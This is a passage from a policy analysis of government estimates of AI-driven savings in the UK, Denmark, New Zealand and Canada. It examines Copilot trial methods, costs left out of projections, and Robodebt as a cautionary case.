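The researchers also deducted nothing for licences, training, new systems or redundancy pay, a much larger omission that has the opposite effect. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) includes costs, and puts the long-term running costs of AI at about a tenth of its gross savings. At that rate the civil service would pay roughly £600 million a year, more than half of the £1.1 billion.

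HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) records £9.2 billion of efficiencies of all kinds. The health department reported £6.4 billion of this. All the other departments together reported £2.8 billion, less than half of what AI alone is estimated to make possible in the civil service.

### From £6.3 billion to £23.7 billion

GDS also has a figure of £23.7 billion a year for the impact of AI and automation on the wider public sector. It would be natural to assume that officials scaled up the £6.3 billion, but they did not. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* describes the £23.7 billion as coming from "previous analysis" of services outside the civil service:

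| Service | Share of tasks automated | Annual value | Staff cost this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 25% | £13.6 billion | £54 billion |
| Education | About a third | £7.5 billion | About £23 billion |
| Police | 29% | £2.6 billion | £9 billion |

The last column divides the value by the share of tasks, assuming that officials valued tasks at staff pay. The guide does not confirm this or explain how GDS chose the shares. It also leaves out the cost of adoption and how much of the benefit would be cash. The £23.7 billion figure is therefore much harder to check than the £6.3 billion figure, although it is almost four times as large.

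The two figures total £30 billion. This is close to the £36 billion that the UK government expects from simplifying and automating work within its £45 billion estimate, but the guide does not show whether one figure includes the other. Adding the £30 billion to the £45 billion would probably count many of the same hours twice.

The estimate that a third of education tasks could be automated needs the most explanation, because teachers spend so much of their day in a room with children. Ledingham and colleagues suggested in December that gains could be even larger outside the civil service than inside it. According to figures they cited from Nuance, a company that sells dictation software, health professionals spend 13.5 hours a week on clinical documentation and 54% of police officers spend at least two hours a day on paperwork. Those figures don't show how much of this work AI could remove.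 The GDS guide gives the health figure as 3.5 hours, presumably by mistake, because it also puts documentation at nearly a third of clinicians' working time.

### The Tony Blair Institute's £41 billion

The Tony Blair Institute had produced an even larger estimate in July 2024. It started with a public-sector wage bill of £240 billion. Like the older academic studies, it used task descriptions from O\*NET, which it combined with British employment data. It estimated that AI could partly automate more than 40% of tasks and save a fifth of all staff time. Its definition of AI included sensors and advanced robots as well as software.

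The institute then left out 2.3 million workers in professions with severe shortages, such as doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers. It assumed they would use the time saved to work less unpaid overtime and provide a better service. Leaving them out reduced the saving from a fifth of staff time to a sixth, or £41 billion a year. After running costs of about £4 billion, £37 billion remained.

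| | GDS: civil service | GDS: health, education, police | Tony Blair Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual figure | £6.3 billion | £23.7 billion | £41 billion |
| Where the tasks come from | Job adverts | Not stated | O\*NET |
| Doctors and nurses | Almost none | Health is the largest part | Left out |
| Cost of adoption | Not deducted | Not stated | £4 billion a year in the long run |
| What turns it into cash | Removing 34,182 posts, for £1.1 billion | Not stated | Cutting about a million jobs |

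The GDS figures add up to £30 billion and the institute's to £41 billion. These totals are roughly similar but do little to confirm each other, because the savings come from such different sources. The largest part of the GDS total comes from health, where the institute deliberately counted no savings from doctors or nurses.

The institute was more open than GDS about what the government would have to do to realise the cash savings, which was to cut the public-sector workforce by about a sixth, or around a million people. Since the 2.3 million workers in shortage professions would keep their jobs, more than one in four of the remaining workers, who number roughly 3.7 million, would have to lose theirs. Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*, reported that the paper estimated about 1.15 million jobs would be lost over two decades.

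A government could also spend the savings on more front-line staff. The institute calculated that 1% of GDP would pay for a third more NHS workers.

The Tony Blair Institute says the net benefits it estimates are only somewhat sensitive to the cost and speed of the rollout, which is unsurprising because it assumes savings of about ten times the running costs. A government's willingness to cut a million jobs matters far more than either. The institute also modelled a future in which better AI saves a further 1% of staff time each year, which would raise the net saving from nearly 1.3% of GDP to 1.9% by 2050. This is a useful way to allow for progress, though the rate is assumed rather than based on a forecast of what AI will be able to do.

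### Counting transactions instead of tasks

Analysts can also start from the cases officials handle. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (2024) examined AI's potential to help automate 143 million government transactions. A transaction is easier to count than a task in a job advert, and a department can time it.

The count also gives a rough check on the GDS figure. Saving one minute on each of 143 million transactions a year would free about 2.4 million hours, or the time of roughly 1,600 officials who each work 1,500 hours a year. AI would have to save almost an hour and a half on every transaction to free the time of the 140,000 people in the GDS estimate. Much of the GDS total must therefore come from other work, such as policy, analysis, management and internal administration, where saved time is harder to turn into cash because the tasks vary so much.

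## Savings set in advance as staffing targets or budget cuts

The £6.3 billion estimate for the British civil service is calculated from tasks. A government can instead decide first how many staff to free up or how much to cut, then expect AI to help deliver the result. Denmark, New Zealand and Canada have each done a version of this.

| | Denmark | New Zealand | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did ministers fix? | At least 30,000 FTEs freed | About 8,700 fewer jobs and NZ$2.4 billion over four years | C$13 billion a year |
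| By when? | 2035 | Mid-2029 for the jobs | 2028–29 |
| How much is due to AI? | All of it | Not stated | Not stated |
| Do budgets fall? | Left to yearly negotiations | Yes, by 2%, then 5%, then 5% | Yes, by up to 15% in most departments |

### Denmark's 30,000 full-time equivalents

When the Danish government presented its AI strategy in December 2024, it gave a group of civil servants until March to propose how many full-time equivalent public-sector jobs AI could free by 2030. Before the group had a method for estimating the number, the government required it to fall between 10,000 and 99,999, according to doi.dk's *The government wants to be a world leader in AI* (2024). That range covers every five-digit number, so ministers had apparently decided only that the total should be in the tens of thousands. The finance minister, Nicolai Wammen, said he wanted fewer employees in administration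 and more working directly with citizens.

The Digital Task Force for Artificial Intelligence, set up jointly by the national government, municipalities and regions, published the target in *More time for what truly matters* (2025) in June 2025, three months late. The three levels of government announced a "joint political ambition" to free at least 50 million hours, "equivalent to at least 30,000 FTEs", by 2035. That was five years later than the previous deadline, though an unspecified "significant part" was still due by 2030.

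Dividing the hours by the FTEs gives 1,667 hours a year per person, which is a reasonable working year. The task force's report contains no other calculation. It doesn't list the tasks that AI would take over, the time saved on each, the share of staff who would use the tools or the cost. In April, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen, who chaired parliament's digital committee, had asked for the assumptions behind the figure (*DIU Alm.del*, 2025). In May, the digital minister, Stage (2025), described the coming figure as a political ambition.

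Plesner and Justesen, researchers at Copenhagen Business School, wrote in the newspaper Berlingske that it was unclear where the figure of 30,000 came from and that probably nobody would ever be able to measure such a reduction. They quoted the head of Odense's municipal administration, who had compared the exercise to the game "think of a number". A Danish strategy from 2022 had already promised to free 10,000 full-time equivalents with new technology.

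The target may still be achievable. The Danish public sector employs the equivalent of roughly 800,000 full-time staff, so 50 million hours comes to about 17 minutes per person per working day. That is less than the 26 minutes that British officials reported saving with Copilot. But the task force did not explain how anyone would count or use time saved in such small amounts.

Nor did the target settle what the freed time is for. The task force named three uses: relieving staff shortages, improving services and moving resources to other priorities. The first two leave spending where it is, while the third could mean smaller budgets for some agencies. Bech-Nielsen tried several times to find out which to expect:

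- In December 2024 she asked whether "freeing labour" meant dismissals, and whether these would come before or after any efficiency gains. The minister replied, in Stage's *Aktstk. 78* (2024), that the yearly budget negotiations would deal with the gains.
- In June 2025 she asked whether the government would budget for savings before achieving them. The answer, Stage's *DIU Alm.del* (2025), repeated the three uses and gave neither a yes nor a no.
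- She also asked whether the freed resources would be used before anyone had documented the effects. Stage referred her to the previous answer.

A municipality that buys a time-saving tool therefore can't tell whether it will end up with more time for care or a smaller budget. That uncertainty could discourage managers from reporting time saved, because reported savings are the easiest for a finance ministry to take out of the budget.

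The task force listed DKK 40.6 million (about €5.4 million) for three projects, on bone fractures, route planning and speech-to-text. The parties agreed to supply the "necessary" money for wider use in yearly budget deals, but did not estimate the total cost. They also made the target depend on removing legal barriers, and set a separate goal that no more than 20% of agencies should still cite unclear or outdated law as a significant obstacle.

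### Whether the new Danish government kept the target

Four parties, including Bech-Nielsen's Socialist People's Party, presented a new government on 2 June 2026 after 70 days of negotiations (Simonsen, 2026, *Denmark's New Government*). The new government kept the number she had questioned. Its platform, Statsministeriet's *Det politiske grundlag for firkløverregeringen*, includes at least 30,000 FTEs among the goals for a forthcoming economic plan to 2035.

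The new wording is a little clearer about the purpose, which is now to free time "for other tasks", with employees involved in the work. It is a little weaker about the result, because AI is only "expected to be able to" free the 30,000 FTEs. The platform also promises a fund to speed up the use of AI, but does not say how large it will be. It promises a general legal basis for public bodies to process personal data with AI, which would address one of the barriers the task force had named. A work programme from Regeringen, the Danish government, lists the 2035 plan as something it will present, so the government has not yet published how the target will be divided between ministries, municipalities and regions.

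### How the target compares with consultants' estimates

Ministers had much larger estimates available. Boston Consulting Group's *GenAI* (2024), written for the Confederation of Danish Employers, estimated that generative AI could free the equivalent of 84,000–96,000 full-time employees by 2040, or 10–12% of the expected public workforce.

| Area | FTEs freed by 2040 | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
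| Health and care of older people | 21,000–24,000 | DKK 12–14 billion |
| Childcare, education and training | 27,000–32,000 | DKK 16–18 billion |
| Administration throughout the public sector | 38,000–43,000 | DKK 21–24 billion |
| Published total | 84,000–96,000 | DKK 48–55 billion |

The three areas add up to 86,000–99,000 FTEs, slightly more than the published total. Rounding doesn't explain all of the difference, so some administrative staff in hospitals and schools may be counted twice. The total in kroner is about DKK 570,000 per FTE, which suggests that the consultants valued freed time at the full cost of employing someone. The report's summary mentions no deduction for licences, training or support.

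Boston Consulting Group showed more of its method than the task force did. It used Danish and international studies of how public employees spend their time, then allowed for legal and practical obstacles and a gradual rollout. It called the findings inherently uncertain because nobody had used the technology on a large scale. It also assumed no technical breakthroughs before 2040, and said the potential was therefore probably greater than it estimated. AI has improved so much since August 2024 that this assumption is already out of date, although better models don't remove the legal and practical obstacles.

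DK Nyt's *Kan teknologien frigøre 6.000 medarbejdere årligt* reports that the employers' chief economist called a pace of about 6,000 FTEs a year "realistic", but not quick or easy to achieve. The government's target requires half that pace. A second business group, the Confederation of Danish Industry, put the potential at 22,000 FTEs in 2030 and 55,000 in 2035. Bech-Nielsen asked the minister to confirm that both groups had ignored running costs and assumed helpful changes in the law. Stage (2025) declined to go into detail because the ministry had not been involved in the work.

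A third estimate is the closest to the official target. It comes from a model by the consultancy Implement Economics, presented in slides on the website of KL, the association of Danish municipalities. In the model, AI would replace 5,000–10,000 public jobs in ten years and free time equivalent to another 30,000–40,000 jobs by supporting people in the jobs that remain. On those figures, at most a fifth of the gain would come from replacing whole jobs, where a manager could most easily remove the post.

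The government's figure of 30,000 is small compared with every outside estimate. This could reflect caution, or a compromise between ministers who wanted a large number and municipalities that feared losing money. Without the assumptions behind the figure, nobody can tell which explanation is right or revise the figure as evidence comes in.

### New Zealand's falling budgets

New Zealand's ministers went further and took the money out of future budgets. In a speech on 19 May 2026, Finance Minister Nicola Willis announced plans to save NZ$2.4 billion by merging departments, using more AI and cutting almost 9,000 jobs, according to a New Zealand Herald report reposted in climateerinvest's *New Zealand To Cut 14% Of Government Jobs, Replace Many With AI* (2026). The saving covers four years, according to Indian Weekender's *Govt plans AI-driven public service overhaul, 10,000 jobs at risk*.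 Willis wanted to cut the core public service to about 55,000 people by mid-2029.

That target was based on the public service's past share of the population, not on any study of AI. Willis said the public service had grown to about 1.2% of the population and should return to its "historic norm". In a population of a little over five million, 55,000 people is about 1%.

The New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal Strategy Report 2026* (2026) sets out cuts to most agencies' eligible budgets of 2% from 2026/27, a further 5% from 2027/28 and another 5% from 2028/29. The Treasury calls this a "sinking lid". An agency with an eligible budget of NZ$100 million would have about NZ$98 million in the first year, NZ$93 million in the second and NZ$88 million in the third. If pay and prices rose by 2% a year and the agency got no extra money from the Treasury, its third-year budget would buy about 17% less than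 the original NZ$100 million.

The cuts do not apply to health, schools, defence, intelligence, law and order, or the children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki. Losing 8,700 jobs would shrink the core public service by about 14%. Some of the exempt bodies are part of the core public service, so the other agencies will have to shrink by more than 14% to reach the target, unless the exempt bodies lose staff too.

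Neither the Treasury nor the minister said how much of the NZ$2.4 billion saving would come from AI. The Treasury listed three goals: fewer agencies, lower staff numbers, and digital services and back offices. Its account of the overhaul did not mention AI by name or set aside money for buying AI tools or training people to use them. An agency might get such money elsewhere in the budget, but the announced saving is gross, and nobody can work out from it how much AI would have to contribute.

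The New Zealand Treasury's *Budget at a Glance* (2026) divides the total savings into NZ$424 million moved to frontline services and NZ$2 billion from future budget reductions. More than four-fifths of the total depended on cuts that agencies had not yet made. The Treasury nevertheless counted all of it in the 2026 Budget, where NZ$1.7 billion a year in savings and extra revenue offset part of NZ$3.8 billion in new spending.

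New Zealanders voted in November 2026, about eight months before the first 5% cut was due to take effect. The government formed after the election can therefore still cancel or reduce both of the larger cuts, but it would then have to find other money for spending that the 2026 Budget has already approved.

### Canada's C$13 billion a year

Canada's Budget 2025, presented that November, plans much larger savings of C$13 billion a year by 2028–29 from a review of departments' spending. In July, the finance minister had asked most ministers to find cuts of 7.5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 15% in the third. As in New Zealand, the government set the percentages before it had plans for meeting them.

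Ministers presented AI and automation as one way to run departments with fewer people. Under the budget, the public service would shrink to about 330,000 people by 2028–29, some 40,000 below its peak of almost 368,000. About 10,000 of those jobs were gone by March 2025, before the review began, so AI tools bought under the plan could not have caused that part of the reduction.

Job cuts alone could not save C$13 billion a year. Even at C$150,000 for each post, removing 40,000 would save C$6 billion. Some of the rest comes from ordinary spending cuts rather than efficiencies. The budget's annex, which lists savings by organisation, shows that the government will spend less on foreign aid and will pay veterans C$6 per gram for medical cannabis instead of C$8.50.

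The annex gives sums and short descriptions, but no separate total for AI. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who advises parliament on public finances, has asked the government for the missing detail. Without that detail for each organisation, including posts removed, work stopped and money spent on technology, parliament can check whether the departments stayed within their budgets but not how they did it.

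### How a cut can succeed while the service shrinks

If a finance ministry cuts an agency's budget and the agency stays within it, the accounts show a saving whether software took over the work, staff worked faster and made more mistakes, or the work stopped.

Suppose an office of 100 people decides 50,000 applications a year and gets 2% of them wrong. The ministry cuts the office's budget by 12%, and 12 people leave.

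| What happens next | Staff | Decisions a year | Decisions per person | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| AI takes over part of the work | 88 | 50,000 | 568 | 1,000 |
| Nothing replaces the 12 people | 88 | 44,000 | 500 | 880 |
| Staff hurry to keep up | 88 | 50,000 | 568 | 3,000 |

The ministry would record the same 12% saving in each of the last three rows. If nothing replaces the staff, 6,000 people a year join a queue that does not appear in the accounts. If staff hurry, output per person rises and the problem shows up only in the error rate. The office might also shift work to others, for example by making applicants collect documents that officials used to look up.

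In Denmark, the region around Copenhagen dismissed about a sixth of its medical secretaries when it introduced a new electronic health record system, because it expected the software to take over their work. The secretaries had also been coordinating care and checking quality. According to Plesner and Justesen, the national audit office found that productivity fell and the expected gains did not appear, partly because the region had to hire administrative staff again. The system was not an AI product, but the same mistake could easily happen with one, because a list of the secretaries' typing tasks would have left out the coordination and quality checks.

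To show that AI had replaced the work, an agency would need to publish several things together, starting from before the cut:

- the number of cases received, completed and waiting, and how long people wait;
- error rates, complaints and successful appeals;
- staff hours per case, counting overtime, contractors and time spent checking the AI's output;
- spending on AI, including training and support;
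- a list of tasks that the agency has stopped doing or passed to someone else.

Even those figures would not separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, such as simpler rules or an easier mix of cases. The best evidence would come from introducing the tool in some offices before others and comparing the offices over the same months. A government that cuts every office's budget on the same day can still make this comparison if it introduces the tool at different times.

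The quality figures matter because a tool that fails can seem almost as good as one that works. A manager told Plesner and Justesen about an AI system that assessed referrals correctly 92–96% of the time, compared with 98% for staff working by hand. The system therefore made two to four times as many mistakes, and the organisation soon abandoned it.

### The argument for fixing the budget first

Finance ministries have sound reasons to set savings in advance instead of waiting for agencies to offer them. An agency that keeps its whole budget has little reason to turn saved time into fewer posts. Its managers would usually rather keep their staff, but they know far more than the ministry about which work is unnecessary, and a fixed cut makes them use that knowledge. The ministry also avoids relying on estimates that can change by billions of pounds when an analyst adjusts one threshold.

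The New Zealand Treasury could also point to recent growth in the public service, which expanded from about 47,000 people in 2017 to more than 65,000 in 2023, almost three times as fast as the labour force. Back-office jobs grew faster than frontline ones, and some of those roles could probably go. Denmark's finance ministry makes a similar case for reducing administration in Finansministeriet's *Flerårigt arbejdsprogram for staten*, but it starts with which tasks to cut. The government had removed tasks equivalent to about 1,000 FTEs, and planned fewer rules and inspections alongside digital tools. It also accepted that AI would require investment.

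This argument is a better reason for cutting budgets than for crediting the cuts to AI. New Zealand's 5% cut applies equally to an agency that mostly answers letters and one that mostly sends inspectors into the field, although AI can do far more of the first agency's work. A ministry that expected AI to deliver the savings would set different percentages for different kinds of work and pay for the software before cutting budgets.

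A cut also takes effect on a fixed date, but an AI project may be late or fail. Plesner and Justesen cite a February 2023 Danish government review of early public-sector AI projects. Only one of the seven completed projects, a tool for sorting mail, had gone into use by then. The other six had run into poor data, legal problems and a lack of practical benefit, and today's much more capable systems solve only some of these.

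Fixed budgets can force reform when managers have slack and enough warning. When managers have neither, a budget cut mostly forces them to choose which service to reduce, and ministers should say so when they announce the cut.

Danish budget law already has a more cautious rule for uncertain gains. The finance ministry wrote in *FIU Alm.del*, an answer about a business group's reform proposals, that the government could use money from some reforms with uncertain effects only once it could observe their effects on employment and public finances. New Zealand's Treasury, by contrast, counted its savings up to three years ahead. If Danish officials apply this rule to AI, they cannot spend the savings from the 30,000 FTEs until someone has measured them.

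## What trials and audits have measured

Task-based estimates and staffing targets both depend on how much time AI saves at work. Governments have tested this mainly with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. Most of the published trials began in 2024, and most relied on staff to estimate how much time they saved.

### How 26 minutes a day became two weeks a year

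The best-known figure, an average self-reported saving of 26 minutes a day, comes from a British trial that ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024. The Government Digital Service gave Copilot licences to 20,000 employees of 12 public bodies and, towards the end, surveyed them on how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. According to the service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), staff chose from ranges that started at "none or less than 5 minutes" and ended at "more than an hour". Officials calculated the average using the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes.

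Counting the top range as 60 minutes makes the average a little too low, but respondents had no option to report that Copilot had slowed them down, which makes the average too high. Global Government Forum's *Measuring up* lists this missing option among the common weaknesses of such research, and adds that people are very poor at reporting how they use their time.

The survey drew 7,115 replies, so almost two-thirds of the licence holders did not answer. Those who did were unusually keen users. Only 2% of them had never used Copilot, while the usage data suggest that about a fifth of all licence holders had not used it in the previous month. On the users' own estimates, the average saving across all 20,000 licence holders was probably between about 9 and 26 minutes a day. The lower figure assumes that everyone who did not reply saved nothing, which is too pessimistic because many of them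 did use the tool.

Officials then scaled the 26 minutes up to a full working year and got 13 days. The government's press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, reported this as "nearly 2 working weeks". Thirteen working days is more than two and a half working weeks, so the press office seems to have mistaken them for calendar days and understated the result.

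The press release equates the trial's time savings with giving 1,130 people a full year back. That matches 20,000 people saving 13 days each, if a working year has 230 days. A note to editors describes the average as covering "the full cohort of 20,000 individuals", although most of the cohort never supplied a figure. A minister told MPs the same day that the trial had used a "robust methodology" (UK Parliament, 2025).

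The Government Digital Service was more careful in its own report, writing that it had not been able to identify how staff spent the time they saved. The trial therefore provides one term of the minutes-to-money formula, the time each user saves, but not how much of that time went to useful work. Still, 82% of users did not want to go back to working without the tool, and several with dyslexia or dyspraxia said it had greatly improved their working lives.

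### What happened when a department checked the work

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 bodies, ran a closer study of its own, reported in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). For a week, 300 of the department's licence holders kept a diary in which they recorded how long each task took with Copilot and guessed how long it would have taken without it.

Analysts then made a correction that the larger trial had not made. They counted time as lost if the user had thrown away Copilot's output or had done the task only because Copilot was available. The average saving on data analysis fell from 2 hours per task to 0.6, and generating images went from saving 1.5 hours to wasting 0.5. After the correction, drafting documents had the largest saving, at 1.3 hours, down from 1.5.

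The department also observed six staff with Copilot and five without it doing short tasks. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
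| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

With so few people, one unusually good or bad worker could change any of these averages, so they are weak evidence of how well Copilot handles spreadsheets in general. But the slides show that a survey about minutes can miss poor work. Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner and would have reported a saving, although somebody would have had to redo their slides.

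The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in those who had them. These findings are weak evidence against a gain, because the department said that productivity was not a key aim of the study and that it had collected little data on it. Use was also light, with only 30% of licence holders opening Copilot on an average working day. Some users told interviewers that they had spent the saved time on strategic work, while others had gone to training sessions or taken a lunchtime walk. The department left value for money to a separate assessment.

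### Trials with a comparison group

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was the first to compare a large group of Copilot users with colleagues who did not have it. It surveyed both groups in early 2025 and, after adjusting for differences in grade, job and enthusiasm for AI, estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks (DWP, 2026). However, the licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by their peers, and the department took no measurements before the trial. Only head-office staff took part, so the result does not cover jobcentres.

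HMRC, the UK tax authority, allocated 3,000 Copilot licences at random to avoid the bias that comes from studying volunteers. It estimated a saving of about 60 minutes a week after adjusting for uneven use and for who had answered the survey, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. The estimate still relied on staff's own reports.

The UK health department announced in October 2025 that Copilot saved NHS staff 43 minutes a day. More than 30,000 people took part in the trial, but Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?*, citing a freedom of information request reported in the magazine Private Eye, traced the figure to 86 case studies that the participating organisations had put forward. Accenture, a consultancy that sells Copilot installations, produced the evaluation, which also contained a much lower estimate of four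 hours a month, or about 12 minutes a working day.

| Trial | Basis of the figure | Comparison with non-users | Minutes saved per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHS | 86 chosen case studies | None | 43 |
| 12 government bodies | 7,115 survey replies | None | 26 |
| DWP | 1,716 survey replies from users | 2,535 non-users, not random | 19 |
| HMRC | 3,000 licences | Random allocation | About 12 |

The estimates get smaller as the methods get stricter, which is what one would expect if enthusiasts are more likely both to volunteer and to overestimate their savings. But the four organisations also do different work, which may explain part of the difference. Tax officials, for example, may write fewer documents than policy staff.

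HMRC seems to have planned for modest savings. Horton (2025), in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout*, reported that the department expected to save two million hours a year and to have 50,000 licences in 2026. If the projection covers all of those licences, the saving is 40 hours per person a year, or close to an hour a week.

Specialist tools may save more time. More than 1,000 technical staff in 50 British departments and agencies tried AI coding assistants and saved an average of 56 minutes a day, according to Markson (2025), in *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official*. Australian results for Copilot were less encouraging. The Australian Treasury (2025) found that most participants used it two or three times a week or less, and that it did not meet their high expectations. Australia's government-wide trial was much larger, with nearly 5,765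 licences in 56 agencies, but it too relied on participants' own assessments, according to *Methodological limitations*.

A British experiment avoided self-reports altogether. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 500 people recruited online did common work tasks, with or without a leading model from early 2025. Those with AI scored 25% higher on quality, but overall they were not significantly faster. The results varied a lot by task:

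- In monitoring information and in drafting technical specifications, AI raised quality by 22–23% and saved no time.
- In interpreting information for others, it cut the time by 42% and left quality unchanged.
- In planning and prioritising work, it made no significant difference to either.

The participants were not civil servants, and the institute calls the results preliminary because the sample was small. Still, a survey measuring only time saved would have missed most of the benefit in this experiment and overstated the benefit of the business department's slides.

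### What staff and municipalities report outside trials

By autumn 2025 many more officials had AI tools, and the annual Civil Service People Survey asked about them for the first time. In that survey, 27% of respondents said AI saved them at least an hour a week (Dunton 2026, *People Survey 2025*). The survey drew 343,961 replies from 102 organisations, far more than any trial, and included people who had no AI tool or did not want one. The share reporting that saving ranged from 57% at the technology ministry, DSIT, to 6.5% at the Scottish courts service. HMRC and DWP, which employ many people in routine casework, had the lowest share of the major departments, at 22%.

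An hour a week is a low threshold, less than half of what saving 26 minutes a day would add up to. The answers do not show how much more than an hour people saved, but they allow a rough comparison with the estimate, based on task scores, that AI could free 5.2 million civil service hours a week. If the 27% share held across the whole civil service and everyone else saved almost an hour, each person in the 27% would have to save about 35 hours a week, nearly their entire working time, to reach 5.2 million. The comparison shows that officials had noticed little of the estimated potential by late 2025, though it does not refute the estimate, which assumes full adoption.

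Danish municipalities have reported even smaller savings. DataEthics.eu's *The Ticking Data Bomb* puts their total saving after three years of generative AI at 34.35 full-time equivalents, about 0.1% of the national target of 30,000. One municipality, Næstved, accounted for 29 of the 34.35.

The figure of 34.35 FTEs is too uncertain to rely on, though it has become a common illustration of failure. The article gives neither the source of the count nor the definition of a saving, so the figure could represent posts removed, hours that managers estimated, or a mixture. Næstved accounts for 29 of the FTEs, and all the other municipalities together for just over five. It is more likely that most of the others had not counted their savings than that AI saved them almost nothing, in which case the total reflects Danish record-keeping more than the effects of AI.

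Danish authorities continue to announce savings without showing how they will achieve them. Computerworld's *Region skal frigøre 180 millioner kroner med AI og digital teknologi* (2026) reports that Region Østdanmark, in eastern Denmark, is supposed to free DKK 180 million in healthcare with AI and other digital technology, but faced criticism in September 2026 for a lack of documentation. Two months later, the Computerworld column *Vi måler AI i sparede årsværk* (2026) warned that the government risked counting the national savings before the technology worked.

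### What Parliament asked and what departments could answer

Few audits of savings from generative AI have been published, so in Britain Parliament has done much of the checking. In a House of Lords debate in September 2025, a minister said the government's assessment indicated significant economic benefits from wide use of AI. The opposition peer Viscount Camrose replied that time savings "do not equate to productivity" and cited £573 million of AI spending (Hansard, *Civil Service*, 2025).

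The Public Accounts Committee examines whether public money is well spent. On 5 March 2026 its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, wrote to Catherine Little, the civil service's chief operating officer. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, he asked how officials had calculated the 26 minutes, which tasks they had analysed and whether they had left any groups out. He then raised what he called "bigger questions" about how saved time would turn into benefits for the public sector and whether those benefits would exceed the costs.

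According to the trial report, the savings were self-reported, as Clifton-Brown had guessed. No grade was formally excluded, but only 14 administrative assistants replied. DSIT's analysis had classed 62% of that grade's work as routine, more than for any other grade. The trial therefore provides almost no evidence about the staff whose work officials thought AI could most easily take over.

The permanent secretary of DSIT, its most senior official, replied on 23 March, the committee's deadline. The committee published the reply on 20 April (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from Permanent Secretary of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026) and continued to ask DSIT about the state of government technology.

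Two later letters show that the government lacks much of the information needed to calculate a net saving. According to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026), the department said on 21 May that it could not produce a prioritised list of old computer systems across government because its 2024 data were incomplete and out of date, and the ratings of how bad a system was did not correspond well to how much inefficiency it caused. On 14 July the permanent secretary, Emran Mian, wrote that the government did not have "clear AI demand forecasts". Mian (2026) promised to publish detailed performance data once they were mature and consistent enough, but gave no date. The letter's firmest target, which would add people to the payroll before AI removed any, is for digital specialists to make up 10% of the civil service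 by 2030, up from about 5%.

### Costs that projections leave out

Global Government Forum notes that productivity figures rarely include the technology's lifetime costs, and that future costs are uncertain. Clifton-Brown's letter lists several of these costs, and the trials give a rough idea of how large some of them are.

- **Licences.** Office Watch puts the NHS's Copilot deal at around £120 million for 505,000 staff, or about £240 each.
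- **Training.** HMRC requires a 90-minute course before it switches on a licence. For 50,000 people that takes 75,000 hours. Many users also need time to experiment, and the business department found that at least two hours of self-directed learning went with higher satisfaction.
- **Checking.** In the business department's diaries, users spent longer checking slides in 30% of cases and code in 29%. Emails took less time to check in about half of cases.
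- **Old IT systems.** If an AI tool cannot reach the records in an old system, staff have to copy information across or pay for a connection.
- **Security and maintenance.** Departments need people to control what the tool can see and to keep it running.
- **Correcting errors.** In the diaries, 22% of respondents said that Copilot had presented them with false or misleading information as fact. A mistake that reaches the public costs much more to correct than one that an official catches.

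Licences and basic training cost little compared with the value of the time saved, even on the lower estimates. If an hour of staff time costs £30, an NHS employee has to do only eight extra hours of useful work to cover the £240. At HMRC's rate of an hour a week, staff recover the time spent on the training course in a week and a half. The strictest trial could therefore give a department good reason to buy Copilot, even though the department would not get any cash back.

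Errors are much harder to budget for, because their cost depends on how many people they affect and how long they go unnoticed. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that studies measure error rates and service quality as well as time and money, and publish ranges instead of a single number, according to Civil Service World's *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*.

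### How Robodebt cost more than it was meant to save

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clear example of how errors can wipe out a projected saving, though it predates generative AI and used simple arithmetic. Between 2016 and 2019, the government took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records and divided it evenly across 26 fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, the government demanded money back unless the person could prove they didn't owe it.

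Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose their job and correctly claim benefits for the other half. The calculation would spread their annual income of A$26,000 evenly across the year, giving A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when they earned nothing. They would then receive a demand to repay benefits to which they had been fully entitled. Officials had previously checked such cases by hand, and much of the expected saving came from removing that check.

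The government conceded in court in November 2019 that debts based only on this averaging were invalid. Scott Morrison, the social services minister when the scheme was planned, had projected savings of A$1.7 billion. Sinclair (2026), in *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*, puts the cost of redress at A$2.4 billion so far. Most of that is refunds and cancelled debts, so much of the "saving" was money the government had no right to.

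Robodebt shows why a department should not count a saving until it knows how many of its decisions are upheld when challenged. A year into the scheme, the accounts would have looked like a success, with more debts raised by fewer staff. The comparison with AI assistants is imperfect, because an official who drafts an email with Copilot normally reads it before sending it, and the fault in Robodebt was a rule that people chose.

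### What better models change

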